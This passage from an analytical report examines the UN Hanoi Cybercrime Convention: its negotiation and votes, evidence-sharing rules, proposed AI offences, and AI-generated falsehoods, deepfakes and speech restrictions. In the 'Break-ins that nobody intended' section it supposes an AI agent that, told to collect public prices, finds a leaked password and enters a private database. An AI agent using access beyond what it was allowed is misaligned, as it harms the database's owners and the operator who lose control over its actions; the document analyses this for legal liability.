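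Negotiators did not restore the content offences to the draft. At the final session in New York, from 29 July to 9 August 2024, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the draft still omitted crimes that Russia had proposed throughout the talks, "first and foremost" those of a terrorist and extremist nature. CADE, a civil-society project, reports in *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* that Cuba also wanted a longer list, with terrorism, hate speech and crimes against the environment.

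These states received a partial substitute in Article 4. If a state has joined another UN treaty that makes an act a crime, it must ensure that the act is also a crime when committed through computers. A government that has joined a UN drugs treaty, for example, must criminalise online drug dealing. But the article adds no offences to the Hanoi Convention itself, and it does little for "extremism", which has no agreed definition that states could apply to online acts. The preamble mentions terrorism and trafficking in drugs, firearms and people, but not extremism.

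### "Cybercrime" or "ICTs for criminal purposes"

The delegations also disagreed about what to call the prohibited acts. Russia wanted a "comprehensive" convention on countering the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs) "for criminal purposes", a title that would have suited a long list of offences. Most delegations preferred the term "cybercrime".

UNODC's *DTC rolling text* (2023), a September working draft, still had both expressions in brackets and offered a similar choice between "a computer system" and "an information and communications technology device".

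At the final session, Russia argued that "cyber" wording went beyond the committee's mandate. One delegation's *Statement Head of Delegation* (2024) made the same argument, noting that the General Assembly's resolutions called for a convention on ICTs and that every state had voted for that wording in at least one of them. The United States replied that "cybercrime" was the globally accepted term and made the treaty's subject immediately clear. The Czech delegation thought the two expressions meant different things and that the treaty should not treat them as synonyms.

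The negotiators compromised on the wording. The Hanoi Convention's main title uses "cybercrime", while its subtitle refers to crimes committed by means of ICT systems and the sharing of electronic evidence. The articles on offences use "information and communications technology system".

This concession to Russia changed the law very little. The Budapest Convention defines a computer system as a device, or a group of connected devices, that processes data automatically under the control of a program. The Hanoi Convention's definition of an ICT system adds only that the system "gathers" and "stores" data. A server running an AI model fits either definition, so breaking into it is a crime under both treaties.

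Article 2 of the Hanoi Convention defines fifteen terms, but not "cybercrime". States could not agree on the general concept, but they did agree on eleven acts. Russia, however, dissociated itself from the consensus on the title and announced that it would make an interpretive statement when it signed or ratified the convention.

### The votes of August 2024

Delegations disagreed over the human rights clauses until the last week of negotiations. In January 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Pakistan, Russia and others proposed deleting the article that placed safeguards on police powers. They considered it redundant because the draft already had a general article on human rights. Russia and Iran suggested removing the general article as well, which weakened the argument that the safeguards were redundant.

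A year later Iran opposed explicit references to human rights, arguing that the committee was not writing a human rights treaty. GI-TOC (2024), a research network on organised crime, lists Russia, China, India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Cuba among the states that supported Iran's position. At the final session, China and Iraq said human rights should not become an obstacle to cross-border cooperation. New Zealand, Canada, the United States and others answered that leaving them out would itself be an obstacle. Their point has some practical force, because officials bound to respect rights at home will hesitate to send data abroad under a treaty that omits them.

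On 8 August 2024 the chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, proposed approving the whole text by consensus. Iran objected to several provisions and asked for votes on deleting them. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records the results and the name of every state that voted.

| Text that Iran wanted to delete | For deletion | Against | Abstaining |
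|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2): the convention does not permit the suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| "And without right" in Article 14(1), on child abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| Article 14(3): optional limits on what counts as such material | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| "And without right" in Article 16(1), on intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 |
| Article 16(3): optional extension to images of some people under 18 | 34 | 99 | 19 |
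| Article 24: safeguards on police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Article 40(22): no duty to assist in persecution | 25 | 109 | 17 |

Iran lost every vote, but the votes concerned different issues. On Articles 14 and 16, Iran and its allies wanted a stricter rule because they feared that the phrase "without right" would let offenders claim a right to possess child abuse material. Iran's *Explanation of Position* (2024) describes the delegation's purpose as fighting child sexual exploitation "without exception". Switzerland and others replied that national authorities needed the words "without right" to act against such material, and Japan wanted to protect freedom of expression.

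States did not divide into their usual groups in this dispute. Ecuador, Ghana and South Africa voted to keep the human rights clause in Article 6(2), but also to delete the limits in Article 14(3), which allow a state to punish only material that shows an existing person, or only visual depictions of abuse. India voted to delete the human rights clause and to keep "without right" in Article 14(1).

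The votes on rights divided states more predictably, although China was cautious. It abstained on deleting Article 6(2), which affects how a state may use the convention at home, but voted to delete Article 40(22), which other countries can use to refuse its requests for help. Russia and India voted to delete both.

The winning side had already made some concessions before these votes. In January 2023, the draft article on safeguards required police powers to respect proportionality, necessity and legality, and to protect privacy and personal data. Some delegations objected that these principles did not exist, or did not mean the same thing, in every legal system. Article 24 of the final text keeps only proportionality from that list. It requires protection of human rights under international law, but provides for court review and other specific controls "in accordance with and pursuant to"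 each state's domestic law. After the votes, the committee approved the convention without a further vote.

### How breadth returned through "serious crime"

The Hanoi Convention requires states to criminalise only eleven offences, but it requires them to help one another collect electronic evidence of those offences and of any other "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. This duty covers a murder if the killer's messages are on a foreign server, and it may cover political speech if a country's law sets a long enough maximum sentence for it.

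Walker and Oliveira (2024) argue in *The final call* that the ability to collect and share electronic evidence drove the negotiations and was the main objective of many countries. For cooperation between states, the committee adopted the middle of the earlier draft's three options, which covers serious crimes. It went further for domestic police powers, which Article 23 applies to electronic evidence of any criminal offence, as the Budapest Convention already did.

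States had disagreed in Vienna over whether extremism is a harm that every country should punish. Agreeing on the four-year threshold let them avoid that question.

Cooperation on serious crime covers electronic evidence, but the articles on extradition (Article 37) and on confiscating criminal proceeds apply only to the convention's own offences. A state may therefore be able to use the convention to request a dissident's messages, but it would need another legal basis to have the dissident arrested and extradited for the same speech.

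### An "extremist" post with a five-year penalty

Suppose state A punishes "extremist" posts with up to five years in prison. Someone publishes a post calling for a region of A to become independent. The author used a social network based in state B, and A asks B for the author's name, address and log-in records. Both states have joined the Hanoi Convention, and neither has another treaty with the other on legal assistance. (If they had one, its rules would normally apply to the request in place of most of Article 40.)

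The post is not an offence under Articles 7 to 17, so country A has to rely on the serious-crime rule. Article 2 does not specify whose law sets the sentence, but the natural reading is that A's law counts, because A is bringing the prosecution. The threshold applies to the maximum sentence, so A's five-year maximum is enough even if a court might only impose a fine. If the maximum were three years, A could not use the convention to obtain the data.

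**Preserving the data.** A will probably begin by asking B to stop the company from deleting the records. B must then have the company keep them for at least 60 days, and A can ask that nobody tell the user. Dual criminality is not required at this stage, so B may have to preserve records about a post that is legal in B. B can refuse if it has made a reservation under Article 42(5) and has reason to believe that dual criminality will be missing at the time of disclosure. It can also refuse on a few of the grounds that apply to disclosure, including harm to its essential interests and the risk of persecution.

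**Dual criminality.** A next requests the data itself. Article 40(8) lets B decline if the post is not a crime in B. A peaceful call for independence is legal in many countries, so those countries could refuse. If the post had instead urged readers to bomb a police station, B would probably punish it too, perhaps as incitement to violence, and could not refuse for lack of dual criminality. The article permits B to refuse but does not require it to, so B may still help A with a prosecution that B's own courts would throw out.

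Article 6(1) requires B to carry out the convention consistently with its obligations under international human rights law, so B can't cite the convention to justify violating the author's freedom of expression. Under Article 24, the domestic safeguards on B's police powers also apply when B uses those powers for A. Under Article 36, B need not transfer personal data if doing so would break its data protection laws. How much these clauses protect the author depends heavily on B's own law and on whether its courts enforce it.

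B can refuse under Article 40(21) if it considers the request likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, or if its own law would prohibit the same search in a similar domestic case. Article 40(22), which Iran tried to delete, fits the example best. Under it, B need not help if it has substantial grounds for believing that A wants to punish the author for their political opinions, sex, race, language, religion, nationality or ethnic origin.

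Costa Rica, supported by France, Canada, the United States and others, had asked for a separate exception for political offences. Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan rejected it as subjective. That exception would have let B refuse because of the nature of the act, whereas Article 40(22) requires B to find evidence of A's motive, which A is unlikely to put in writing. B must also give reasons for any refusal and, before refusing under Article 40(21), discuss with A whether it could assist on certain conditions.

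In practice, the result depends on B. If B protects political speech and has competent officials, A will probably get no more than a temporary freeze on the data. If B has a similar law against extremism, dual criminality is satisfied and B may have little desire to refuse on other grounds. The convention gives the author, who might have fled A years ago and never set foot in B, no procedure for challenging B's decision before an international body.

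### Critics and defenders

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, urged states to vote against the convention in the General Assembly. It welcomed Iran's defeat but called the remaining text "riddled with unresolved human rights issues". Technology companies were also critical, and CADE reports that industry and civil society agreed to an unprecedented degree before the last session. Both wanted a treaty limited to core cybercrime, with strong safeguards and clear requirements of criminal intent. New Zealand shared part of this concern and told the final session that the chapters on police powers and cooperation went beyond the treaty's main purpose.

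The Council of Europe's *United Nations treaty on cybercrime agreed by the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024) calls the agreement "an important achievement", even though the new treaty is a rival to the Council's own Budapest Convention. During the talks, Alexander Seger, the Council's head of cybercrime, had predicted that most states would end up supporting a text very similar to the Budapest Convention, and he was largely right about the offences. In its draft resolution, the committee argued that the evidence rules would help investigators of corruption, terrorism, human trafficking and other crimes that leave traces on computers abroad.

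The convention's defenders have the stronger argument about what it makes criminal. It does not require any state to ban extremist posts or false news, and more than 100 states voted to keep the clauses against suppression and persecution. Defenders can also fairly say that two governments determined to pursue each other's dissidents do not need a UN treaty to do so. According to a note on Article 35, states may continue to cooperate in other ways outside the convention.

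The critics are more persuasive about everyday requests. The requesting state has to summarize the relevant facts, but it can describe a separatist blogger as a recruiter for terrorists. An official in the receiving state then has to detect the political motive from a few paragraphs, perhaps with dozens of other requests waiting. The convention also requires every member country to have a contact point available day and night. That will help when hackers attack a hospital, but a government pursuing its own critics can use it too.

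Like the Hanoi Convention, the Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence well beyond its own offences, so Russia did not invent this breadth. The two treaties differ partly in who can join. Any state may join the Hanoi Convention, including those that wanted it to list subversion and extremism as crimes. The convention omits those offences, but these states may still get help collecting evidence of them if the crime carries a long enough sentence and the other state is willing.

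### Signatures, ratifications and the next negotiation

The Hanoi Convention was not yet in force in late 2026. Mexico had wanted to require 60 ratifications so that the treaty would start with broad support, while Russia had wanted only 30 so that it would start soon. The committee settled on 40. By mid-November 2026 the convention apparently had 96 signatures, up from 74 soon after the ceremony in Hanoi, but still only three ratifications. States can sign until 31 December 2026 and join by accession after that.

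The United States had not signed. In 2024 it had argued for the word "cybercrime" and voted against all of Iran's deletions, so its absence weakens the side that kept the list of crimes short and preserved the safeguards. Some supporters of the treaty have different reservations. Besides Russia's planned statement on the title, Nigeria dissociated itself from parts of Article 14, which it said were contrary to its laws and cultural norms, and Cuba indicated that it did not feel bound by certain provisions.

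The list of offences could still grow. Under the resolution that adopted the convention, the Ad Hoc Committee must also negotiate a supplementary protocol on, among other things, "additional criminal offences as appropriate". Pakistan wanted those talks to begin immediately to review the list of crimes. Mexico, Malaysia, France, Germany and others thought it was too early while states still disagreed about scope. Bannelier had warned in 2023 that content offences could return through a protocol, and in 2026 governments began to propose offences involving AI as well.

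The committee's first formal session on the protocol is due in Vienna in January 2027, with another in New York later that year. Negotiators can draft new offences at these sessions, but the conference of the parties may consider adopting a protocol only once the convention has at least 60 parties. Adoption requires consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority. The protocol would then bind only the parties that chose to join it.

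## Should the criminal use of AI be a separate offence?

Russia and China want the supplementary protocol to the Hanoi Convention to include offences that mention AI by name. The convention is technology-neutral, so a prosecutor applying it does not have to show how an offender wrote a virus or faked a phone call. The EU, the United Kingdom and several other governments therefore want to know what the existing offences miss before they agree to new ones.

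### The mandate and the January session

General Assembly resolution 79/243, which adopted the convention, also provided for the talks on a protocol. Paragraph 5 of the United Nations draft of the resolution refers to "additional criminal offences as appropriate". Russia can read this as an instruction to negotiate, while opponents can argue from "as appropriate" that states need no further offences. Ian Tennant of GI-TOC wrote in mid-2024, before the convention's text was final, that a protocol was gaining support among the countries, led by Russia, that wanted a longer list of crimes.

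The committee is due to meet in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* places the second session in New York in 2028.

The delegates may not get far with the protocol in January 2027, because they have not yet agreed on rules of procedure for the conference of the parties, the body that will oversee the convention. When they met in January 2026 to write the rules, they disagreed on how far NGOs and companies could take part. Russia and the African Group wanted tight restrictions, while the EU, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted open participation. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last meeting, the chair, Eduardo Paes Saboia of Brazil, told delegates that if they could not settle the rules at the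 start of the January 2027 session, the protocol would have to wait at least another year. The Russian Foreign Ministry nevertheless expects negotiations on the protocol to start that month, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

Adoption must wait until the convention has 60 parties, though the committee can draft offences in the meantime. In early December 2026, the convention still had only three parties (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*).

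### What governments have proposed

Russia presented a draft protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention in June 2026 at the UN's commission on crime prevention, according to the Russian technology site SecurityLab. Meduza lists eleven offences that were in Russia's 2021 draft of the convention but not in the final text. Russia now wants at least seven of them back: terrorism, extremism, drug trafficking, arms trafficking, inducing suicide, drawing minors into unlawful acts, and rehabilitating Nazism or justifying genocide. The protocol also covers the criminal use of AI, which appears to be a new addition. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), the fullest account of the draft, also describes a catch-all clause. It would preserve the criminalisation of any other intentional unlawful act that someone commits through an ICT system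 and that causes substantial harm.

In an earlier paper, the Russian Foreign Ministry expected the protocol to contain only additional crimes. But the 2026 draft also extends police powers to electronic surveillance, online undercover operations, and searches in one country at the request of another.

Russian officials have given different reasons for the protocol. In August 2026 Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council that states needed it to prevent the use of new technologies for terrorism, RAPSI reported. In November Grigory Lukyantsev, who handles human rights at the Foreign Ministry, spoke mainly about protecting young people. He also warned that manipulating search algorithms and chatbot answers could promote convenient interpretations of events and steer public opinion. This warning fits the broad concept of information security, because the harm is to what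 people believe. Lukyantsev called the Hanoi Convention the first universal treaty on information security, although negotiators had put "cybercrime" in its title over Russia's objections.

China's proposal is shorter but deals with AI more specifically. It would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. It also covers terrorism, extortion, prohibited goods, online gambling and intellectual property, and could make companies liable for supplying advertising, technical support or payment services to criminals if they knew or should have known about the crime.

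Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States, in its submission, called the committee's talks premature because the convention is not in force and nobody has tested it in practice. The United States wants governments to decide whether they need a protocol before they discuss its contents. That order is reasonable, although the United States has not signed the convention and so may contribute little to testing it.

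Other governments would consider new offences if someone first showed a gap. The United Kingdom proposes asking whether the convention is insufficient, and then whether other international frameworks also fail to solve the problem. Norway opposes new offences for conduct that existing treaties already cover, and for crimes whose nature, scale and effect change little when committed with ICTs. New Zealand argues that a new technology or criminal threat does not by itself justify new treaty obligations. The EU wants an evidence-based assessment of needs and would limit any additions to clearly defined, cyber-specific conduct.

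Brazil, Ecuador and Nigeria broadly support going ahead, but with a limited protocol. Brazil has raised violence against women and children that technology makes easier, and warns against offences that lack enough international agreement. Ecuador would include emerging offences and electronic evidence, with proportionality and human rights protections. Sierra Leone stresses dual criminality and judicial review in the country receiving a request. Algeria is more interested in faster cooperation through joint investigations and secure exchange of evidence, which would not require an AI offence. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* divides the early submissions into two models: a protocol limited to clearly defined cyber offences, and one that also regulates content and national security. Brazil fits neither model neatly, since its concern about violence goes beyond attacks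 on computers but does not extend to extremism.

### The elements of an AI offence

An offence always specifies some conduct and usually an intent. It may also require a result that the conduct brings about, and a harm. The fraud article of the Hanoi Convention requires all four, so it is a useful comparison for the two AI proposals. The table uses the draft convention that the United Nations (2024) published for the final vote, Anjum and Abdalla's description of China's offence, and Lukyantsev's description of Russia's.

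| Element | Hanoi Convention, fraud by deception | China, false information using AI | Russia, criminal use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Deceiving a person about facts through an ICT system | Disseminating false information with AI | Using AI |
| Intent | Intentional, with the dishonest aim of gaining money or property | Intentional | An unlawful purpose |
| Result | The person does something they would not otherwise have done | None described | None described |
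| Harm | Someone loses property | None described | None described |

These are summaries, and the articles themselves may be narrower, but negotiators would have to argue about the elements that the summaries leave out. In China's offence, "intentional" could apply only to the act of disseminating. Someone who forwards an AI-written report in good faith has disseminated it intentionally, so the article would also have to require that they knew it was false. If the offence doesn't require any result, disseminating a false report that nobody believes could be a crime.

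Russia's formula has a different weakness because it depends on what is unlawful. In most legal systems, an act can be unlawful without being a crime, as when a tenant breaks a lease. If "unlawful" means contrary to national law, each government would decide through its own laws what the AI offence covers. A country that bans insults to the president could then treat an insulting AI-generated cartoon as a criminal use of AI. The catch-all clause at least requires substantial harm, but one government may consider a damaged reputation substantial harm and another may not.

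China's rule for service providers would lower the standard of fault to "should have known". The Hanoi Convention already requires states to punish people who intentionally act as accomplices to its offences, which covers a payment company's manager who knowingly moves money for a fraud ring. China's rule would add managers who did not know but, in a court's view, ought to have found out. One argument for this is that large scam operations need advertisements and payment accounts, and the companies supplying them can profit by not asking questions. Anjum and Abdalla fear that overbroad liability would turn companies into extensions of law enforcement. How broad the liability is would depend largely on which signs a company had to notice. A rule limited to firms that ignore repeated police warnings would be easier to defend than a general duty to watch customers. The EU opposes any protocol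 that puts obligations directly on companies.

### The argument for a separate offence

The argument for naming AI in a criminal treaty holds only if AI changes the scale or nature of a crime, existing offences do not cover the changed crime, and a treaty offence would close that gap.

The claim about scale is the easiest to accept. The Russian Federation said something similar in 2024 about crimes committed through ICTs generally, calling the scale of the damage and the speed at which it spreads enormous. AI plausibly strengthens that point, since one fraudster can now run many conversations at once in languages he does not speak. But scale is normally a reason for a longer sentence, not a new offence. Someone who defrauds a thousand people has committed the same crime a thousand times, and the convention already lets states provide for aggravating circumstances. A change in the nature of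 the crime would be a better reason for a new offence. A cloned voice defeats the old precaution of recognising the person on the line, but the caller is still deceiving someone for money.

Governments can examine case by case whether existing offences miss such acts. Marotta and Madnick (2025) did this in *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, assessing the convention against more than 70 documented incidents from 2023 to 2025. For the UK's test, the important cases would be those in which someone did serious harm and no article described the conduct. The absence of the word "AI" from an article is not enough, because the articles don't mention e-mail or telephones either. Anjum and Abdalla also argue, on grounds of technological neutrality, that using AI does not automatically turn an act into a new category of crime, so states should first identify the conduct that existing law does not cover.

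Supporters of a protocol fairly point out that, at the present rate of ratification, it could be years before anyone knows how well the convention works, and that criminals will continue to use AI in the meantime. But governments can already look for evidence in their own prosecutions and in experience with the Budapest Convention, whose technology-neutral offences have been in use for two decades. A case that a prosecutor had to drop because no offence fitted the use of AI would be good evidence for a protocol.

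Even where there is a gap, a new offence might not close it. A country that shelters fraudsters could stay out of the protocol. The protocol's drafters would have to define AI broadly enough for the definition to last, but narrowly enough to exclude spell-checkers. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a fake voice, for example, came from a program rather than a human mimic, which they don't have to do in an ordinary fraud case. They might have to prove this after the offender had deleted the program.

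A treaty offence would nevertheless help investigators, because every party would have to make the act a crime and could no longer refuse another party's request for evidence on the ground that the act was legal at home. Investigators could also use the convention's rules on extradition and confiscation if the protocol applied them to its own offences, as its sponsors would presumably want. This would add little for fraud, which is already a crime nearly everywhere, and would matter most for acts that some states punish and others protect.

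### A cloned voice, a virus and a death toll

Suppose a caller uses an AI copy of a young woman's voice to tell her father that the police have arrested her and that she needs bail. He transfers €5,000. This meets every element of Article 13, because the caller deceived the father through an ICT system, the deception made him pay, he lost money, and the caller acted dishonestly for gain. Using the cloned voice to get past a bank's voice check and into an account could also be illegal access under Article 7.

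If the father hangs up, he has lost nothing, and a state need not punish the caller, because the convention permits states to punish attempts but does not oblige them to. The same gap exists when the caller imitates the daughter without software, so a duty to punish attempted fraud would close it better than an AI offence. The Russian and Chinese proposals would probably both cover the call, but mainly by creating a second offence for what is already a crime.

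Suppose a man tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to write ransomware and use it to lock a dental clinic's files until the clinic pays. Article 11 covers producing or obtaining a program designed primarily for such an attack, with the intent to use it, so it hardly matters that the man didn't write the code himself. Because he intended the result and used the agent as his tool, Article 9 on damaging data applies once the files are locked, and Article 10 also applies if the clinic's system seriously breaks down.

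The liability of the agent's supplier is less clear. A general-purpose AI model is not designed primarily for crime, so a company that sells one does not commit the Article 11 offence merely because a customer misuses it. A seller who adapts a model for breaking into computers and advertises it to criminals may well commit the offence. China's provider clause could also cover a company that sold a general-purpose model and should have known what the customer was doing. For malware, the proposals would therefore add more liability for suppliers than for attackers.

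The third act, a false report, fits none of the eleven offences. After an earthquake kills 40 people, a blogger has a chatbot write a news story that puts the toll at 4,000, and he posts it knowing the figure is wrong. He has not broken into any system or altered anyone's data. The Council of Europe's comparison of the two cybercrime treaties shows that the forgery article concerns false data that someone intends others to treat as authentic for legal purposes, such as a forged death certificate submitted to an insurer. The story isn't fraud either, unless he uses it to collect donations and keeps the money.

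China's offence would cover the blogger's report exactly. Russia's AI offence would cover it if the report was unlawful under the applicable national law, and Russia's catch-all clause could apply if the report also caused substantial harm, for example by sending rescuers to the wrong district. If a protocol included China's offence, another member state could no longer refuse a request for the blogger's data on the basis that the report was legal there. It could still refuse if it had substantial grounds to believe that the request was political persecution.

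So the proposals would mainly add rules on false information, the area where governments agree least. A false death toll can cause panic and waste rescuers' time, but the reference to AI is hard to justify. If the blogger had typed the same story himself, the same readers would have panicked, but he would have committed no offence under China's clause. A rule aimed at what AI changes might require that someone flood a disaster area with thousands of fabricated reports. China's clause, as Anjum and Abdalla describe it, has no such requirement. It is better understood as a narrower version of the false-information offence that China proposed without success in January 2023. It also resembles China's policy at home, where, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), a draft cybercrime law would have companies report AI-generated "rumors" to the police. Any such offence would also have to satisfy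 the human rights rules on restricting speech.

### Break-ins that nobody intended

In these examples, a person decided to do something wrong. With AI agents, a break-in can also happen without anyone making that decision. Suppose a retailer tells an agent to collect competitors' prices from public websites, and the agent finds a leaked password and uses it to enter a private database.

Nobody appears to have committed illegal access, because neither the retailer's staff nor the AI agent's developer intended the intrusion, and a court cannot imprison the agent. The convention requires states to hold companies liable for taking part in its offences, but here there may be no offence. National law could be stricter, since the convention sets only a minimum.

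The answer may change if the retailer knew of the danger. Suppose the agent had done the same thing a week earlier and the manager restarted it without fixing it. Some legal systems count a result as intended if the person foresaw that it was likely and accepted it. Others call this recklessness and keep it separate from intent. The convention does not settle the point, so the manager could be a criminal in one member state but not in another.

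Neither proposal for an AI offence seems to cover the retailer's case, the situation in which AI differs most from earlier tools. Russia's proposal requires someone to use AI for an unlawful purpose, and its catch-all clause is limited to intentional acts. China's "should have known" standard comes closest because it does not require intent, but it applies to companies whose services a criminal is using, and there is no criminal in the retailer's case.

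The Council of Europe has begun to study the question separately from the Hanoi talks. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) took it up in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for the Council's committee on crime problems as a follow-up to the AI convention. A working group then collected governments' views, and the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes replies from Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Czechia, among others.

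States could fill the gap with an offence of negligence, such as failing to take reasonable precautions when running an agent that can break into computers. A prosecutor would have to prove what a person did or failed to do, not what the agent "intended". But governments would have to agree on which precautions are reasonable, and some would object to imprisoning people for carelessness with a technology that its own developers do not fully understand. Governments could more easily agree on a duty to report an intrusion to the country affected. As with the duty to report a nuclear accident, officials would not first have to establish that anyone was at fault.

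## False and harmful AI-generated content

Rules on AI-generated content often treat false information and very different kinds of harmful content as one problem. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services, for example, put "false and harmful information" in the same clause as obscenity, separatism and ethnic hatred. At the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026, General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock similarly warned about AI that spreads misinformation and AI that incites violence as if they were a single danger (Donmez, 2026).

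This section separates four categories of content because governments agree far more about some than others. A false statement is an untrue claim, such as an invented death toll, whether a person or a program wrote it. Deceptive synthetic media are realistic pictures, recordings and videos that a program made or altered, such as a recording of a minister's cloned voice. Incitement urges people to attack or discriminate against others, even if every fact in it is true. The last category is sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent.

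One post can belong to several categories. A faked video of a refugee committing a murder, with a call for revenge underneath, is false, synthetic and an incitement. But a court would have to consider each category separately, asking whether the claim is untrue, whether the recording is authentic, and what the call for revenge is likely to make people do. For a sexual image, it would ask who is in the picture, how old they are and whether they consented.

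### Sexual images

States agree most about sexual images of children. A protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires its parties to criminalize producing and distributing them, as do the Budapest and Hanoi conventions. The Lanzarote Convention of 2007, a treaty against child sexual abuse that any state may join, had 48 parties in 2026, according to the Council of Europe.

In the Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026), the committees that oversee the Budapest and Lanzarote conventions take the view that both treaties apply to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, including those of children who do not exist, and to altered photographs of real children. Both treaties already cover realistic images. The committees add that offenders use AI-generated material to groom and extort children, and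 that it makes abuse seem normal and complicates detection.

Despite this interpretation, both treaties let a government enter a reservation excluding certain images that do not show a real child, and the committees could only encourage governments to review those reservations. The Hanoi Convention has a similar option, which Iran tried and failed to have deleted in 2024. A fully synthetic picture can therefore be illegal in one member state and legal in another, which may refuse to help with the investigation.

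Governments are under pressure to adopt the wider rule. In February 2026 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, asked them to criminalise AI-generated abuse material explicitly. It cited a study's estimate that at least 1.2 million children had been affected across 11 countries, according to CADE's *UNICEF calls for criminalisation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The EU's Parliament and Council have since agreed to make it a crime even to design or distribute an AI system intended to produce such material, according to Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse*.

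States have only recently agreed on rules for intimate images of adults, and the Hanoi Convention's offence does not clearly cover AI-generated ones. Article 16 defines an intimate image as a visual recording, "made by any means", that was private at the time of the recording. If someone uses AI to make a woman appear naked in a holiday photograph, no private moment was recorded. A prosecutor could rely on "made by any means", but a court that reads criminal law strictly might acquit. Under the test that the United Kingdom proposed for a protocol, this gap is better evidence for one than most of what Russia and China have offered.

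Some national laws already cover these images. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including "digital forgeries" made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. An EU ban on the tools used to make such images took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban followed a scandal early that year, when people used Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, to remove clothing from pictures of real people, as The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* recounts.

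The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans images of adults only if they are realistic, show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and lack that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". This excludes cartoons and nudes that don't depict an identifiable person. A company may not sell a system that it intends for making the banned images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the rule only if they deliberately use a system to make such images. The regulation cites these limits to justify its interference with free expression.

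The EU ban's narrow definition also excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. It would therefore apparently allow some of the Grok images behind the outrage, which included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Enforcement has started slowly. On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services.

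### The Covenant's test for restricting speech

States that have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights may restrict speech only in ways the covenant allows. Its Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, regardless of frontiers. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) is the fullest guide to when a state may restrict that freedom. The comment is not binding, but many courts take the committee's views seriously.

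Suppose a government bans AI-generated "rumours" that disturb public order. A woman asks a chatbot to turn her neighbours' complaints into an article claiming that a chemical plant is poisoning the local river. She believes the claim and posts the article. Tests later show that the river is clean, and the police charge her.

The text the woman published is almost certainly protected expression. The committee reads Article 19 as covering every form of expression, online and in print, including deeply offensive speech. A program drafted the text, but that should make little difference because she chose to publish it and her neighbours have a right to receive information. Her opinion that the plant is dangerous has even stronger protection, since the Covenant allows no restriction on holding an opinion.

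A restriction on speech must be based on a public law that is precise enough for people to know what they may say, and that law cannot let officials decide as they please. "Rumour" is a poor term by this standard because it could mean either a false report or an unconfirmed one, and most early news of a disaster is unconfirmed. The woman also could not easily tell how much help from a chatbot makes an article "AI-generated".

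States may restrict expression only to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Preventing panic about drinking water could qualify as protecting public order or public health. Protecting the government's image is not a permitted purpose, and the committee specifically rules out punishing publishers or journalists solely because they criticise the government.

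The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that it must be able to achieve its purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and be in proportion to the interest at stake. The government must also show "a direct and immediate connection" between the post and a specific threat, and the committee gives it no special leeway in judging this. Here, officials could have published the test results and asked the woman to correct her article. If nobody was in danger of being hurt, prosecuting her was neither necessary nor proportionate. The committee also advises against punishing people for untrue statements about public figures if they published them in error and without malice.

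A general ban on AI rumours would therefore violate the Covenant. The committee comes close to saying so when it states that the Covenant does not permit a general prohibition of erroneous opinions. The use of AI may still affect whether a restriction is proportionate, because proportionality depends partly on how speech spreads. A government would have a much stronger case against a man who uses an AI system to send 50,000 households a fake evacuation order, knowing that people could be hurt in the rush. The case would rest on what he knew, the danger he created and the number of households he reached.

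The test does not bind every state. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, as Human Rights Watch notes. Cuba has also signed but not ratified, and Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore have not signed. The encyclopedia article *ICCPR 1966* counts 174 parties as of June 2024. Russia, India, the United States and all EU members are parties. If a protocol to the Hanoi Convention included an offence as broad as China's proposal on AI falsehoods, most governments could not join it without breaching the Covenant or adding conditions that the proposal lacks.

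### Incitement and the racism protocol

Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to ban propaganda for war and "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. According to the committee, each of these bans must still meet the conditions of Article 19, so a government cannot avoid those conditions by calling a critic hateful.

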